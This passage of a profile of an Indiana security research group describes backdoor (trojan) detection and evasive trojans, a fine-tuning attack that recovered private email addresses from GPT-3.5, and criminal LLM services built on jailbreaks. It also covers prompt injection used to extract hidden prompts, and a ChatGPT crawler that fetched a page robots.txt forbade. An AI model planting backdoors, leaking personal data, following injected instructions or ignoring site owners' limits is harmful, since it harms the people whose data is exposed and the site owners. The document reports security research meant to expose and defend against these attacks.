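The TrojAI programme paid for much of this research. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. Wang and Haixu Tang led Indiana's part of a project run by Perspecta Labs, later Peraton Labs. According to Wang, Indiana received $704,980 for work from July 2020 to October 2022 and $1,133,213 for the following two years.

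In 2022, members of the group entered the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition at NeurIPS. It attracted 193 teams, of which 70 submitted results. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, described its five tracks:

- **Trojan detection:** decide which networks in a collection contain a trojan.
- **Target label prediction:** work out which class the attacker wants a trojaned network to choose.
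- **Trigger synthesis:** find the shape and position of the trigger.
- **Evasive trojans:** build 200 trojaned networks that standard detectors cannot distinguish from clean ones.
- **Final round:** detect trojans made with one of the best methods from the evasive track.

Wang's CV lists wins in the evasive track and the final round. The organizers credited the evasive-track win to Di Tang and the final-round win jointly to Di Tang and a team called IUB, the usual abbreviation for Indiana University Bloomington. They did not name Wang. NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022) also lists two first-place teams for the final round.

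The organizers scored detectors by how often they ranked a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a score of 50% is no better than chance. Against Di Tang's trojans, the best of three standard detectors scored 49.3%, compared with 94.1% against ordinary trojans. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing some detectors below 50%, where a defender could do better than chance by reversing the detector's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the organizers' own evasive trojans after allowing for this.

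In the final round, both winning teams scored 100% on trojans built with another team's method, while the standard detectors scored between 49% and 60.3%. The IUB team had trained a neural network to detect trojans directly from the numbers that make up a model. The models tested were small networks for reading handwritten digits, and the organizers had supplied labelled training examples. The result showed that a new detector may easily find a trojan that fools existing ones, but it did not show that detection would be as easy in larger models.

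The group also kept working on attacks. In 2024, it published a way to make backdoors harder to reverse-engineer, with Rui Zhu as first author, and a way to plant a backdoor in a running model by flipping bits in its memory.

### Where backdoor detection stands

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI's final report, describes mixed results. Its many authors include Wang, Haixu Tang, Di Tang and Rui Zhu. Trigger inversion, arguably the programme's most successful approach, works backwards from a model to find an input that sets off the backdoor, but it requires a lot of computation. Inspecting a model's numbers for statistical oddities is much faster but becomes less effective as models grow. Methods developed for images often failed on language, and removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remains unsolved.

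Backdoors are even harder to detect in large language models than in image classifiers. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes to check, but a language model can produce almost any text, and the backdoor's trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues called traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for such models. One TrojAI team separated clean and trojaned language models perfectly in a 2024 test by looking for phrases the models had memorised unusually well. But the report reviewed experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor from a language model and sometimes made it harder to find.

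## What has his group shown about large language models?

Wang's group has published research on large language models (LLMs) since late 2023. The group has shown that further training can bring back personal data a model seemed to have lost, and has documented how criminals were selling services built on LLMs. More recent papers he co-authored examine whether AI companies' web crawlers respect website owners' wishes, and how well AI agents resist hidden instructions.

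### Recovering personal data through fine-tuning

LLMs learn from huge collections of web text, which include people's names, addresses and phone numbers. Companies train their models to refuse requests for these details. Users can sometimes get around the refusal, but the model then usually makes up an answer. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier. The group had previously used this effect to suppress backdoors.

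In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on their own examples. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could use this service to recover forgotten personal data. Xiaoyi Chen, Siyuan Tang and Rui Zhu of Indiana contributed equally to the paper, and Wang and Haixu Tang were co-authors. It appeared online in October 2023 and at CCS in 2024.

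Suppose an attacker wants the email addresses of people whose details were in the training data. Fine-tuning the model on those addresses would teach it the answers, but the attacker would have to know them already. The researchers used other people's addresses instead. They treated the training data as a set S of pairs, each linking a name to an address, and split it in two:

S = S₁ ∪ S₂

The attacker knows the pairs in S₁ and wants those in S₂, which is usually much larger. They write each known pair as a short sentence in a fixed format and fine-tune the model on these sentences, stopping before it fits them too closely. They then use the same format to ask about the people in S₂. The attack works if training on the known pairs changes the model roughly as training on the unknown pairs would.

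To find out why it worked, the team examined GPT-2, an older model that anyone can download. Forgetting had mainly disrupted the model's representations of the pairs in its last layer, leaving them largely intact in most of the others. Fine-tuning on a few pairs helped restore the last layer's representations of other pairs of the same kind.

With GPT-2, the attack recovered up to 35.19% of the private email addresses in a collection from the energy company Enron. It recovered at most 6.16% of locations in European human rights cases and 2.08% of social security numbers in a third dataset. Overall, it found about ten times as many personal details as attacks on the model without fine-tuning. Larger models leaked more, and ten genuine examples worked almost as well as a larger set.

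The attack also worked on two newer models, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA-2-7b, which the researchers fine-tuned through commercial services (Microsoft's Azure for LLaMA). After training on ten examples, GPT-3.5 gave nearly 70% of the email addresses correctly. An attack cost less than $20, and neither service had any protection against it.

The 70% figure probably doesn't apply to other personal data. Organizations often build email addresses from people's names, so a model that has learned the pattern can guess some of them, but it can't guess social security numbers this way. The attacker also needs a few real examples from the training data, though Chen and colleagues noted that these could come from earlier leaks or from datasets known to have been used in training.

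The researchers deleted the details they had extracted and reported the problem to the providers. OpenAI acknowledged the findings. The New York Times covered the work on 22 December 2023, in an article that Wang lists in his CV.

### Criminal services built on LLMs

Wang and Xiaojing Liao had studied criminal markets for years before criminals began selling LLMs. "Reading Thieves' Cant" (2018) is about the coded vocabulary criminals use online. That September, Wang became lead investigator on a $1.2 million NSF project to find illicit online businesses by automatically analyzing the text they leave behind. He also lists a 2020 paper on learning about e-commerce fraud through automated chats with criminals, and a 2022 paper on drug sellers who manipulated searches for local businesses.

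The NSF project helped pay for the group's study of what it called "Mallas", short for malicious LLM applications. In *Malla* (2024), first author Zilong Lin, Jian Cui, Liao and Wang, all then at Indiana, set out to measure this new market and test its products. They presented the paper at that year's USENIX Security Symposium.

They collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. They searched these for 145 terms related to LLMs, filtered the results with GPT-4 and checked the rest by hand. This left 25 listings for 14 services, which mostly offered to write malicious software, phishing emails or scam websites.

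The team obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying, under rules agreed with the university's ethics board. Some sellers suspected the team were researchers. Others, including the seller of WormGPT, the best-known service, took the team's money and sent nothing.

The researchers also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where people share chatbots they have set up. They flagged chatbots whose descriptions suggested bad intentions and tested each with malicious requests. They counted a chatbot if it gave a usable answer in at least one of three attempts. They found 198 this way, which brought the total to 212.

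That total can give a misleading picture of the criminal market, because more than nine in ten of the "Mallas" were chatbots on ordinary public websites. Only 14 were products for sale underground, but that market was growing quickly. The first listing appeared in April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August.

Most prices were below $200 a month, while one conventional piece of malware sold for $399. Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses and found that WormGPT had taken in $28,325 in less than two months. The payments show demand, but some may have come from cheated customers, since the researchers and other buyers reported paying for WormGPT without getting access.

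### Which models the criminals used

None of the services the team identified ran on a model the criminals had built from scratch. Many used a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Others used "uncensored" models, which answer harmful requests without a jailbreak.

The researchers identified some models from a service's source code, web page or network traffic. For three services, they trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models to recognize a model by its output. In tests, about 87% of its identifications were right (precision), and it found about 87% of each model's answers (recall).

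| Model | Services for sale | Public chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 3 | 174 |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | 0 | 6 |
| OpenAI Davinci-003 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI Davinci-002 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude-instant | 0 | 14 |
| Anthropic Claude 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pygmalion-13B | 0 | 2 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 1 | 0 |

The table leaves out two of the nine services. Both relied on jailbreaks, and the team did not name a model for either. The last two models in the table were modified versions of Meta's Llama models that anyone could download. Lin and colleagues also classed the two Davinci models as uncensored, although OpenAI ran them itself.

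The team collected 182 different jailbreak prompts. Many were visible on the chatbots' pages, but 55 chatbots hid theirs. The researchers recovered the prompts from 54 of these by using prompt injection, which means putting text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The researchers' text made the chatbots repeat the instructions their makers had given them.

### How well the criminal services worked

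To compare quality, the researchers took 31 malicious requests from the sellers' advertisements and gave each one to every service and chatbot three times. They checked whether the answers had the right format and whether code ran, emails were easy to read and websites opened in a browser. They then ran the answers through common security scanners.

The best service produced code that compiled and escaped detection in 67% of its answers, compared with 5% for the worst. Higher prices did not reliably mean better output, as one service costing $120 a month wrote worse code and emails than another that cost $10. Two security professionals examined 30 pieces of code that had passed every check and found that 26 were malicious.

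The services did badly on a harder task, which was to write programs that would exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system. The team tried the results on a copy of the system. Of the 50 programs, 22 compiled and none worked. Many just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it.

The phishing messages were also less convincing than those already in circulation. In an online survey with 83 valid responses, participants recognized 78% of the Malla emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants were suspicious in general, labelling more than a third of the genuine emails as phishing. They also could not see senders' addresses or web addresses, which people normally use to spot fraud.

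Lin and colleagues looked for signs that criminals had used such material in real attacks by comparing their samples with 71 recent phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing pages, but found no close match. The search was limited, since a slightly different request would have produced different text. Still, the study gives much better evidence that criminals were selling these services than that the services caused harm.

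### What the authors asked companies to do

Wang's group reported its findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and to the chatbot sites Poe and FlowGPT. Poe asked for the names of the chatbots in November 2023, but FlowGPT did not reply. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

They asked model providers to make well-protected models the default and to give only vetted users access to uncensored ones. They also published the jailbreaks they had collected so that providers could improve their filters and safety training. They criticized FlowGPT for offering an uncensored model without clear rules and urged the companies hosting the sellers' online shops to watch for such sellers.

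Providers can act on these requests only while they control the model. Three of the nine services stopped working when OpenAI retired its Davinci models in January 2024. FreedomGPT, which used a downloadable model, was still running that March. Nobody can recall a model after people have copied it, so restricting access would work better for future models than for those already released.

New services were still appearing in June 2024, when the group finished the paper. Its quality tests are now mainly of historical interest because all the models involved are obsolete. Current models write far better code, so the failed attacks of 2023 don't show what criminals can do today.

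### Whether AI crawlers obey websites

Cui, Liao and Wang next worked with Mingming Zha of Indiana to study how AI companies gather text from the web. Their study won the Distinguished Paper Award at CCS in 2025.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell bots (automated visitors) which pages to avoid. The convention dates from 1994 and is voluntary, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have said that their bots follow it. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) collected these files from 582,281 popular websites and studied the rules for 18 bots linked to LLMs.

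About 7% of the sites mentioned at least one of these bots. Owners reacted quickly when a company announced a bot. Half of those who added rules for OpenAI's GPTBot did so within 27 days of its announcement. For an Anthropic bot that the company had not documented, it took 209 days to reach half.

Many site owners failed to block bots they apparently wanted to block. Weather.com, for example, used the wrong symbol in its rule against GPTBot, and common software interpreted the rule as giving full access. Another 1,583 sites blocked GPTBot completely but let in Common Crawl's bot, which collects pages for a web archive that AI companies use for training. The researchers also found 98 sites whose written terms prohibited AI training. None blocked all 13 relevant bots, and 18 gave all 13 full access.

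The researchers found their clearest evidence of a bot breaking the rules on a website they had set up. They barred ChatGPT-User, the bot that opens pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, from one folder and then asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in it. According to the server's log for 28 March 2025, the bot read robots.txt and fetched the forbidden page within the same second. OpenAI stated in its documentation that this bot would obey robots.txt. Companies disagree about whether the rules should cover visits requested by users, and Perplexity openly said that its equivalent bot ignored them.

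Cui and colleagues also tested whether LLMs had memorised text from sites that barred the companies' bots. They gave each model a sentence from an article and asked for the next one. Out of 1,796 attempts, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came very close to the original 112 times, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 95 times and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 65 times.

These results are weaker evidence of rule-breaking. With the commercial models, the researchers supplied words from the correct sentence and told the model to use them, which made a close match easier. They had checked their method for false alarms on an open model, where they could control the output more directly. All 1,796 sentences also dated from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until that August, so a company could have collected the text before the owner had any way to refuse that bot. The researchers also noted that a model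 might have learned the text from a licensed copy or a data reseller.

Another team, Kim, Bock and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about the bots in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025). They tracked 130 bots for 40 days while changing the rules in robots.txt. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Cui and colleagues proposed a public register of AI bots and a new robots.txt field for specifying the purpose of a bot's visit. A website owner could then admit a company's bot for search but refuse it for AI training. They also wanted AI companies to let owners check whether their pages were in a training set. The first two measures would help owners state their wishes more clearly, but companies could still ignore those wishes.

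### Prompt injection and AI agents

An AI agent is an LLM that can use tools, for example to read web pages, send email or run programs. This makes prompt injection more dangerous, because an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may be able to control what the agent does as well as what it writes.

Wang co-wrote a survey of prompt injection with researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), NTU and the chipmaker Nvidia. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Peiran Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and tested eight defences. The name Xiaofeng Wang is common, but this author is affiliated with NTU, and his co-author Yuan Tian of UCLA had already worked with him on the security of voice assistants.

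An earlier paper, *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), describes an attack that worked on 31 of 36 real applications. One of its authors is a Xiaofeng Wang, but this may be someone else, because the paper is missing from the publication list in Wang's CV.

The survey traces prompt injection to a lack of separation between trusted and untrusted text. An ordinary program can receive commands and data through different channels, but an agent puts the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page into one text, and the model may treat part of the page as a command. Wang's group had found similar weaknesses in phones and online shops, where software acted on a message without properly checking who had sent it.

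Of the 37 papers on attacks, 23 described attacks designed by hand or with simple rules, and 14 used automated searches for text that would fool the model. Researchers had tested most defences only against attacks of the first kind, so these defences may be weaker than they look.

Wang's group found another flaw in how researchers test defences. In most tests, the user's request contains everything the agent needs to know, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore any instructions it finds elsewhere. But real tasks often depend on such instructions. For instance, if a user asks an agent to set up a program by following its configuration file, the agent has to act on what the file says.

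Peiran Wang and colleagues therefore built AgentPI, a set of tests with five kinds of task that depend on information the agent finds along the way. No defence they tested was secure, useful and fast at once. Defences that controlled the agent's actions could set firm limits, but some used up to three times the normal resources, and others refused too early for the agent to complete complex tasks. Filters that only inspected text used fewer resources but gave no strong protection against sophisticated attacks.

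### Wang's own statements about AI

Wang and his coauthors make the warnings in these papers jointly. The Malla study brought Wang's group the most press attention, and he links to articles about it in Tech Policy Press, Le Monde, the Wall Street Journal and Fast Company. On his homepage, he describes AI as a technology that needs protection and as a tool for protecting other systems, "LTE/5G networks in particular". The homepage gives no general assessment of how dangerous AI is or may become.
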